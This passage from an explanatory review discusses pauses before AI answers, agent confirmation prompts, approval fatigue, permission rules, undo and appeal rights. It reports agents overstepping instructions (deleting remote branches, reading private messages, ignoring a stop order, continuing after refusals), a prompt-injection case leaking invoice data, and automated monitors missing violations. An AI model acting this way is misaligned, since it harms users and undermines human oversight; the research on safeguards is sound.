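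Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that, among answers that appeared gradually, those delayed by busy servers won no more votes than faster ones. They conclude that their results do not support adding a delay to make answers seem thoughtful. Tan and colleagues delayed only the first word, whereas busy servers lengthened the whole process, so both findings can be right.

### What people do while they wait

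In Tan and colleagues' study, 140 participants noticed a delay and described how it affected them. Only 5 mentioned using the time productively, for example to reread the instructions or plan their next question. Others may have done so without mentioning it, but if only 4% of users thought during a delay, overreliance in the earlier example would fall from 60% to about 59%. Another 43 participants took the delay as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

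According to older usability research summarised by Tan and colleagues, attention starts to drift after about 10 seconds. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds for an answer about medicines may open another tab, then come back and accept the answer with no more thought than if it had appeared immediately. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, 12 people said they had adapted to the delays, for instance by putting more into each prompt to avoid another wait. Fuller prompts could make questions clearer, but the wish to avoid another wait could also discourage someone from asking the chatbot to explain a doubtful claim.

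Chen, Zhu and Zheng found signs of that drawback. On the French website, people asked a second question in about 23% of conversations, and each doubling of the wait for the first reply reduced this share by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came in the slowest fifth of conversations, where people typically waited about one to two minutes. In a separate set of 4.4 million ChatGPT replies, people were also less likely to continue after a slower reply. Some may have stopped because they had what they needed, but others may have lost a chance to check the answer.

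### Time pressure

The best moment to provide AI help also depends on how much time people have. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) that found early access to a language model improved critical thinking when people were short of time but could impair it when they had enough. Working alone first may benefit someone with an hour to write a report, but it may leave someone with ten minutes no time to use the help.

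Immediate advice can still be unsafe in an emergency. Early help can improve the average result but make it harder for users to reject the system's mistakes, as in Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles.

### Honest and false reasons for a delay

A designer who adds a delay has to decide what to show during it. The "processing" message in the meal experiment was false, because the simulated AI had nothing to process. Tan and colleagues discuss research on "benevolent deception", in which designers mislead people for their own good. A designer could defend a false message by arguing that it makes the delay easier to accept and gives people time to think.

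But such a message can lead users to trust the system more than it deserves. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe experiments by Buell and Norton (2011) with simulated travel and dating websites, in which people valued a service more when they could watch it working, regardless of how many sites it had actually searched. A false "processing" message could likewise make a chatbot's wrong answer seem better researched. Tan and colleagues warn that novices, who are less able to spot the errors, may also be more likely than experts to overtrust slow answers.

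A false message is therefore hard to justify in a system meant to earn warranted trust, especially when a truthful one could serve the same purpose. A chatbot could tell the man taking sertraline that it has added a 20-second pause so that he can look up ibuprofen in his leaflet. If it instead showed a "processing" message that he later learned was false, he would have reason to doubt its other messages, including accurate warnings about uncertainty.

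Telling users that a pause is deliberate might make it less effective if some people resent the delay. Designers could test this by giving two groups the same pause, telling only one the real reason for it, and comparing how much right and wrong advice each group accepts.

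## Asking for confirmation before an AI agent acts

A pause gives people time to reconsider an AI's answer, but an AI agent may send an email or delete a file without first giving an answer to reconsider. Many agents therefore display a confirmation prompt before certain actions and proceed only if the user approves.

A confirmation prompt gives the user a chance to stop a harmful action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same software). The agent issued a command to delete branches from a remote server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. Software can recognise that such a command is destructive, but only the user knows what they meant. A prompt helps if the user reads it, understands what the action would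 do and compares that with what they wanted.

### Why repetition weakens a prompt

If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, the user will see a harmful request about once every ten days. If reading a request properly takes 15 seconds, the user spends more than four hours reading for each harmful request. Approving without reading is a reasonable habit when most mistakes would take less time than that to repair, but the user may also apply it to a request that would wipe a customer database.

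Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Habituation is a related effect in which people respond less strongly to something they see repeatedly.

Both problems existed before AI agents, as when doctors override drug alerts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that repeated exposure to computer security warnings can reduce people's attention to them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 field experiment in which people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. It also cites a large field study of browser warnings, which found that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design. Better design may therefore slow habituation, even if people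 will always tire of prompts that rarely matter.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Respondents also said they pay more attention to risky requests, with 76.6% checking more closely when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain extra privileges. These figures are self-reported, and the researchers suspect that more people have become less careful than said so.

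### What users of a coding agent approve

Claude Code writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of its permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people approve requests without reading them. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97%, and Anthropic thinks most were probably for safe, routine commands. The rejected plans show that users of the same product don't approve everything. But users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference between the 3% and 39% rejection rates doesn't directly measure attention.

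Many users also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them altogether, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

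Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of an automated check that uses a language model to evaluate each command before it runs. The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
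|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, people rarely caught what the software check missed. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that it allowed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). Using both would have stopped 943 commands, just 6 more than the check alone. The experiment did not test whether people would do better if they saw only a few requests, or worse if they assumed that the check had already caught anything dangerous.

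Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits approval fatigue, although the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Fatigue during the session can explain only a small part of the failure. If testers had stopped 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143 and still approved about 874. Some testers had probably learned to click through prompts long before the study, and others may not have understood the commands.

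The company published these results to justify making the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so someone who rejected every request would have scored 100%.

Anthropic's earlier post partly fills that gap by reporting tests of a previous version of the check. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user's request to tidy up a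 set of changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. A person who reads the prompt can easily say whether they agreed to the action.

Evidence from real use supports the experiment's result, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

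Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a business and its customers depend on. It wrote in the earlier post that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully. This advice is compatible with the 13.6% figure only if people review such changes differently from how the testers clicked through prompts. A team that wants the benefit of personal review has to set aside time for it.

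### Setting the rules in advance

If people tire of answering the same question, a designer could let them answer it once. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and travel arrangements. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond anything the person had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

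One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model decided beforehand which actions could run without asking, and participants approved or denied the rest. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve each action | Model screens first | Rules set in advance |
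|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Seconds spent on decisions and rules | 142 | 120 | 129 |

After adjustment, people who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, but excluding those participants made the gap slightly larger. The rules group also blocked less than the group with the screening model, though that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

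Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, the agent usually asked before overreaching, and participants usually approved. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically.

If these participants had approved overreach at the same rate as those who decided on every action, they would have blocked about 61% of it, about as much as that group did. The difference therefore comes almost entirely from how they answered the prompts. Yan's data don't show why they answered differently. People who had set a rule may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk and treated the prompts as a formality. The more cautious people may also have chosen "never", leaving less cautious people to answer the prompts. That would raise the approval rate among those who were asked, but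 it can't explain why the group as a whole blocked less.

The private-information rule was the clearest missed opportunity. Every action it covered in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything legitimate. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Those 23 then approved 15 requests to read bank transactions and 17 to read private messages. Keeping the decision open was understandable, since they didn't know what the agent would try to do, but "ask" prevents overreach only if the person then refuses.

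Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. The agent offered to make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 88% of the people who decided on every action approved it. Someone who approves $12 travel insurance may want it. Excluding the airport call, the approval rates were still 32% for people who decided on every action and 61% for those who had set rules.

In Yan's study, people who decided on every action blocked about 60% of overreach, while Anthropic's testers stopped about 14% of dangerous commands. Yan's study had much better conditions for case-by-case approval. It used only 18 prompts, so people had little time to get tired. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount of money, the recipient or the data involved, whereas Anthropic's testers had to interpret commands. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so people who paid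 attention soon found something to refuse. They would have much less reason to keep reading if an agent asked hundreds of times and was almost always right. These conditions help explain why approving each action worked, but not why it worked better than rules, since the rules group saw the same descriptions and supervised the same day.

### Showing consequences instead of commands

A confirmation prompt may describe the next action clearly and still leave out what makes it harmful. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that describes only this step gives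 the user no reason to refuse.

One prompt design puts the relevant history on a single screen. It quotes the user's original restriction, then names the exact file and recipient. Above the buttons, it states the combined effect, in this case that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the records behind that statement. The prompt doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to compare it with the restriction.

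Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four displays.

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log, with the user's restriction | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
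| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Between the first display and the last, approval of harmful requests fell by about 31 points and approval of legitimate ones by about 6. People therefore became more cautious and better at telling the two apart.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The full log and the consequence view contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of organising those facts. After adjustment, the consequence view reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 points compared with the full log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It didn't help when the harm depended on several earlier steps in a chain; people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each display.

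A statement of consequences can also mislead, because software has to work out where each file came from and can get this wrong. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor missed 13 of 120 violations. A user who relies on the summary might approve those requests with more confidence than they would without it. This risk is the reason to link each statement to its evidence and to mark where evidence is missing. Hossain and colleagues didn't test whether people notice an incorrect summary.

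Showing a fuller prompt before every action slows people down and leads them to refuse more legitimate requests. Suppose again that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that people behave as they did in this study. Replacing the short description with the consequence view for all 1,000 requests would prevent about 0.3 harmful approvals, but people would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and take nearly five hours longer. If an automated check could narrow the 1,000 requests to 20 that included the harmful one, showing the fuller prompt only for those 20 would prevent just as much harm, with about one extra refusal and six extra minutes.

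### Marking what the user can't undo

Under the rule for placing friction, irreversible actions are among the most likely to warrant a prompt. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should state whether the user can undo the action and how. The same command may delete a file that has a backup or the only copy of a file. A designer could let the agent delete the backed-up file with a brief notice but require an extra confirmation before it deletes an only copy.

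In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had weaknesses that could allow this. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved losses that could not be fully recovered. Missing or inadequate user review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the confirmation prompt told the user too little; some reports fell into both groups. People tend to publish the worst cases, so these figures describe how failures happen but don't measure how often they do.

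It is hard to tell from a command what an agent will do to someone's files. When Zhong and colleagues asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file, the approval prompt contained a script with its own error handling and a search to verify the result. A very short command can be just as uninformative. Approving a routine-looking request to run an installation script allows the agent to run whatever code the script contains.

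The file system YoloFS lets an agent change files freely but holds the changes in a separate area until the user reviews and accepts them. It interrupts the user only when the agent tries to reach a file that the user's rules protect, such as a private key, because reading a secret can't be undone. The prompt names the file and what the agent is trying to do with it. If the user's answer becomes a rule, it applies to that file whichever command the agent tries next.

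On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed nearly all the tasks either way. Codex also averaged 0.4 with its own safeguards. A program approved every request, so the test shows that a designer can remove about half the prompts without making the agent less useful, but not that users would judge the remaining ones well. Users would also have to review a list of changes at the end, and they could approve it as carelessly as a prompt.

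### Fewer prompts and the people who answer them

These results support asking users less often and giving them more information to judge by when the system does ask. But fewer, better-chosen prompts may not be enough to make people answer well. In Yan's study, the screening model cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 and still sent all 7 overreach actions to the user, which raised the share of prompts that concerned overreach from 39% to 70%. People who saw the 10 prompts nevertheless blocked slightly less overreach than those who saw all 18. Perhaps 18 prompts weren't enough to tire anyone, so showing fewer couldn't reduce fatigue.

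Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object more broadly that automation gradually erodes the skills and awareness people need to supervise it. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. A developer who approves one change a week may no longer know the software well enough to spot a mistake.

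They also describe how careless approval could make agents worse. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, a click made out of fatigue counts as a success, and the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants. Their warning applies to permission systems that learn from past clicks. Yan suggests a safer version, in which the system detects repeated approvals for one recipient and proposes a narrow rule that the user must confirm.

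Mitchell and colleagues too blame repeated approvals for fatigue, so they don't ask for more prompts. They recommend limiting what an agent may do without permission, requiring explicit checks before consequential steps, and reviewing related changes as a batch. They also want organisations to give reviewers breaks, rotate them between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They reject the claim that better tools will solve the problem, arguing that no interface can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't understand the work.

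Their argument rests on research into other kinds of automation, studies of AI-assisted writing and early reports from developers. They cite no experiment comparing people who received many prompts with people who received few over months of supervising agents. Anthropic's testers saw plenty of prompts and still approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so frequent prompts don't keep people meaningfully involved either. The objection is a better reason to preserve people's knowledge of the work than to keep asking them to approve each command. Developers' readiness to reject plans suggests that planning is one stage at which to involve them, because they can still change what the agent sets out to do.

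### When developers want an agent to ask

Companies also publish rules about when an agent should check with the user. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. To limit the harm from mistakes during a task, OpenAI recommends controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, says an agent should fill in missing details by itself "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". Both passages leave the model to judge when an assumption is risky enough to justify a question.

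By default, Anthropic's automated check blocks actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, overwriting a project's history or sending internal data outside the company. It treats whatever the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "Can we fix this?" doesn't count as permission to make the change. The request to clean up old branches would fail this test because it was vague and the deletion was irreversible. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

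If an agent looks for another method after a refusal, the user may not know whether it is still respecting that refusal. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. When a prompt offers only "approve" and "deny", users can't specify how much they are refusing. Salerno and colleagues propose letting them choose between refusing a single action, such as opening a password file, and ruling out any approach that requires the password.

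A written instruction to ask first may also fail. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. In 56 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, the model didn't follow the user's instructions. In 28 of those, the instruction had dropped out of the model's working text when the software shortened a long session. A model that followed instructions more reliably wouldn't fix this problem, because the instruction was no longer in its text. For actions that the user can't reverse, the designer therefore needs separate software that holds the action until the user answers, regardless of the model's output.

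## Giving users recourse

When an error gets past every warning and prompt, a system can give users four main forms of recourse: checking the answer, correcting the information behind it, undoing an action, and appealing to a person.

Recourse can help users match their trust to an AI system's reliability by giving them evidence of its errors and by showing the provider where it fails. It can also reduce the harm from a mistake. The four forms of recourse differ in how much they do each of these.

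| Recourse | Evidence for the user | Cost of a mistake | Information for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checking:** a patient compares a chatbot's answer with a drug's leaflet | Whether this answer was right | Lower only if the patient checks before taking the tablet | None, unless the patient reports the error |
| **Correcting:** a claimant changes an income figure that software misread | What the software got wrong | Lower if the correction comes before the decision | The wrong figure and the right one |
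| **Undoing:** a developer restores a file that an agent deleted | Little, since the developer has already noticed the error | The time it takes to restore the file | A record of the reversal, but usually not the reason |
| **Appealing:** a claimant asks a caseworker to reconsider a refusal | A second judgement, ideally with reasons | Lower, but often only after months | A case that a person has reviewed |

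Making an AI system's mistakes easier to undo doesn't by itself improve the calibration of users' trust. A developer who can restore any file may still have no idea how often the agent deletes the wrong one. But poorly calibrated trust then does less harm, and the developer can learn from mistakes without losing much.

Evidence of errors affects how much people want to use a system. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people bid an average of 27 cents to use an AI tool if it had made one error, 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five. It made no reliable difference whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks. Users may therefore respond to errors by using the tool less in general, when it would be more useful to know which kinds of task it fails on. A correction screen could help by grouping past errors, for instance by listing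 the payslips the software misread.

### What a true undo requires

An "undo" button doesn't always restore things to how they were. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone must have saved the earlier state in full, the user must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. An agent's log may record the old state but give the user no way to restore it. If the agent posted a public message, people may have read it before the user deletes it.

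Restoring an old version can also do new damage. If an agent edits a shared document and a colleague then adds a paragraph, restoring the version from before the agent's edit erases the colleague's paragraph. Designers should therefore state exactly what an undo button will restore and warn the user if anyone has changed the file since the agent's edit.

People seem to trust agents less with actions that they can't take back. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files and send messages. The students trusted the agent least, at 3.10 out of 5, on a task in which it emailed a professor, and their desire for it to ask first averaged 4.65. They also regretted letting the agent act without a preview, even when they rated the result successful.

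The study can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of other people seeing the result. Pochampally and colleagues also classed checking a final assignment as irreversible, but that task didn't produce the same drop in trust. However, the agent only identified the right file and looked for missing material, so the student could still check its work before submitting.

### Letting people adjust the output

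The clearest evidence that recourse affects reliance comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), a follow-up to earlier research on algorithm aversion. Participants predicted how high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, and more accurate predictions earned a larger bonus. The researchers told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average, and varied only how much people could change its predictions if they chose to use it.

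| Changes allowed | Chose the model, first study (288 people) | Chose the model, second study (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% | – |
| Up to 10 points on every prediction | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 points on every prediction | – | 71% |
| Up to 2 points on every prediction | – | 68% |

About as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its predictions by 2 points as when they could adjust them by 10, although the smaller adjustment could remove at most 2 points from a typical error of 17.5. The model was equally accurate in every group, so people relied on it more even though it was no more reliable. This helped them because the model predicted better than they did. A company could presumably make a bad model more popular in the same way, by letting users make corrections that change almost nothing.

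In a third study by Dietvorst and colleagues, 818 people used the model and learned how well they had done. For a second round, they chose between using the model unchanged, adjusting it and relying on their own predictions. Depending on the group, the adjustment was limited to 10 points or unlimited.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Model with limited adjustment | 17.90 |
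| Model unchanged | 18.20 |
| Model with unlimited adjustment | 20.25 |
| Own predictions | 24.50 |

People chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in skill. Still, the results suggest that limited adjustment did little harm and unlimited adjustment made the predictions worse. These participants had no information that the model lacked, so they had little basis for correcting it. A benefit claimant knows her own income, so if the software has misread it, limiting her to a small change would leave the mistake in place.

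Having some control also seems to have improved people's opinion of the model. Of those who could adjust it in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who couldn't adjust it. Some of this gap may exist because people who couldn't adjust the model made no predictions of their own in the first round, so they didn't learn how inaccurate their predictions would have been.

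### Whether a remedy makes people careless

A promised remedy could also increase overreliance. On the cost-benefit account of checking, people check less when a mistake would harm them less. This resembles moral hazard in economics, as when people take less care of things they have insured.

Whether this cancels the benefit depends on how well the remedy works. An office manager might pay half of the fake $5,000 invoices that an AI assistant calls genuine, which costs the firm an average of $2,500 each. The bank then offers to recall payments for a $20 fee if the manager reports them within a day.

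- If the manager notices half of the fake payments in time, the average loss falls to $1,255. The manager would have to become careless enough to pay every fake invoice before the firm lost as much as it did without recalls.
- If the manager notices only one in ten in time, the average loss falls to $2,251. Paying 56% of fake invoices instead of 50% would then be enough to cancel the benefit.

The danger is greatest when people overestimate the remedy. A manager who has heard that the bank can recall payments, but not that it can only do so within one day, may check invoices less carefully and still lose the money. The designer should state the time limit where the manager approves the payment.

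A good remedy can also replace some friction. Under the rule for placing friction, a prompt on a $5,000 invoice had a benefit of $40 and a cost of $4.30. If the manager notices half of the fake payments in time to recall them for $20 each, the average loss from paying a fake falls to $2,510 and the benefit of the prompt to about $20, so the prompt is still worthwhile. If the manager could recall every fake payment, the benefit would be only 16 cents and the designer could remove the prompt.

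These figures are invented, and few experiments appear to have varied the recourse people have and measured how much right and wrong advice they accept. Dietvorst and colleagues measured people's use of the model, but participants had to make any changes before they knew the outcome. A direct test would give two groups the same way to undo a mistake and tell only one of them about it beforehand. If the group that was told accepted more wrong advice, knowing about the recourse would have made them less careful.

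### Appeals and perceived fairness

Researchers studying appeals have mostly asked whether people consider a process fair. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people a story in which a bank's algorithm rejects Kim's loan application. They varied whether the bank explained its decision, whether an employee reviewed cases in which the algorithm had low confidence, and whether Kim could appeal. They also varied whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

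Explanations made people rate the information Kim received as fairer, and the right to appeal made them rate the procedure as fairer. The employee's involvement had no detectable effect on the procedure's fairness rating, though separate exploratory results suggested it slightly lowered ratings of how consistent and unbiased the process was.

In one kind of appeal, Kim could object and add information, and the bank would then reassess the application in the same way as before. In the other, a different person would make a new decision from the original information. Both improved ratings of the procedure by similar amounts, but people still tended to disagree that Kim had a say.

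| Average rating, from −3 to 3 | No appeal | Object and add information | New decision by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim had a voice in the process | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim could influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

Participants may have doubted that an appeal would change anything, because they read about a right to appeal but never saw anyone use it. Yurrita and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which no form of appeal improved perceived fairness.

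Human involvement did improve people's opinions in a later experiment. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), 223 people read about a city looking for illegal holiday rentals. They rated a person and an AI system together as more able and more benevolent than a fully automated system.

Neither experiment shows that appeals or reviewers lead to appropriate reliance. People might think a process is fairer because it includes a reviewer, even if the reviewer approves every decision without reading it. Their trust would then rise although the decisions were no more reliable.

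### An appeal against a refused benefit

A right to appeal, on its own, leaves open the details that determine whether an appeal is usable. Imagine a woman who earns €1,100 a month and applies for a housing benefit with an income limit of €1,200. Software reads her bank statement, counts a friend's €300 repayment as income, and puts her monthly income at €1,400. The benefits office refuses her claim.

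The refusal letter should tell the claimant that software helped assess her claim, and explain how to appeal and where to get help. If the office only updates her claim's status on a website, she may not learn of the refusal until the deadline to appeal has passed.

**Reasons.** If the letter lists the €300 payment as income, she can find the mistake in a minute, whereas "Your income is too high" gives her nothing to check. She may also need to know why the office counts such payments. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) argues that people can contest a decision properly only if they also learn the reasoning behind the system's design. If the office had told its developers to treat every incoming payment as income, correcting her figure would fix her claim but leave the same error in other people's.

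The claimant needs enough time to get a statement from her friend, and the office needs a deadline for its reply. An appeal that succeeds after six months is of limited use if she had to leave her flat after two. The office could reduce this harm by paying urgent claims while it reviews them and backdating payments when an appeal succeeds.

The reviewer must be able to see the bank statement, accept new evidence and change the decision. Reviewers are as prone to automation bias as anyone else, so the office could have them work out the claimant's income from the documents before they see the software's figure. It would have to give them time to do so.

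The office could avoid many appeals by showing claimants the figures before it decides. If the woman saw "monthly income: €1,400" and the payments behind it, she could correct the mistake herself. The office would have to verify her correction, since some claimants have a reason to understate their income.

### What reversal rates reveal

Appeals give the office information about its software, but the usual statistic, the share of appealed refusals that reviewers reverse, is easy to mistake for the share of all refusals that are wrong. Suppose the office refuses 1,000 claims, 50 people appeal, and reviewers reverse 30 of the refusals, a reversal rate of 60%. Even if the reviewers judged every appeal correctly, the office would know only that 30 refusals were wrong and 20 were right. The other 950 could all be right or all be wrong, so the true share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from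 3% to 98%.

A random check narrows this range greatly. If staff re-examined 200 of the other 950 refusals and found 16 mistakes, they could estimate that about 76 of the 950 were wrong. Together with the 30 reversals, that would make about 11% of all refusals wrong (plausibly about 8% to 15%). Roughly seven in ten people with a wrongful refusal would then have never appealed.

A low number of appeals doesn't show that claimants trust the system appropriately. They may accept a refusal because it is right, because they assume the computer must be right, or because they can't face the paperwork. Those who appeal may have more time, confidence or help than those who don't, in which case the office would learn least about the errors that affect people without these advantages.

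The office can't measure the software's reliability from appeals alone. A claimant may win because they supplied new evidence rather than because the software made a mistake, or lose because the reviewer deferred to the software. People rarely appeal against a mistake in their favour, so appeals reveal almost nothing about claims that the office wrongly approved. To measure reliability, the office would have to check random samples of both approvals and refusals.

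### Rights under EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless an exception applies, according to the legal website Mondaq. If the exception is based on a contract or the person's explicit consent, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, as is likely for public benefits, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

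Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. How heavily people rely on a system's output can therefore determine which rights the person affected has.

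A 2025 ruling addressed what explanation people can demand for an automated decision. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), a press release, states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company has to explain the procedure and principles it applied but doesn't have to disclose the algorithm. If the details involve trade secrets, a court can examine them in private. By this standard, a letter identifying the €300 payment would help the woman refused a benefit far more than a page of formulas would.

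The EU AI Act adds rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess claims for essential benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Awareness may not be enough, since Skitka's students knew their aid could be wrong and often followed it anyway.

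Article 14 doesn't yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as assessing benefit claims, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. They can demand this explanation from the organisation that used the system, such as the benefits office. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person made with the help of AI. The postponement may not apply to Article 86, because it is in a different chapter of the Act from Article 14.

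### Who answers for a chatbot's mistake

These rules cover decisions about people, but a chatbot can also cause a loss by giving wrong advice. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's mistake, which allowed a customer to recover such a loss. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but Air Canada didn't give bereavement fares after travel.

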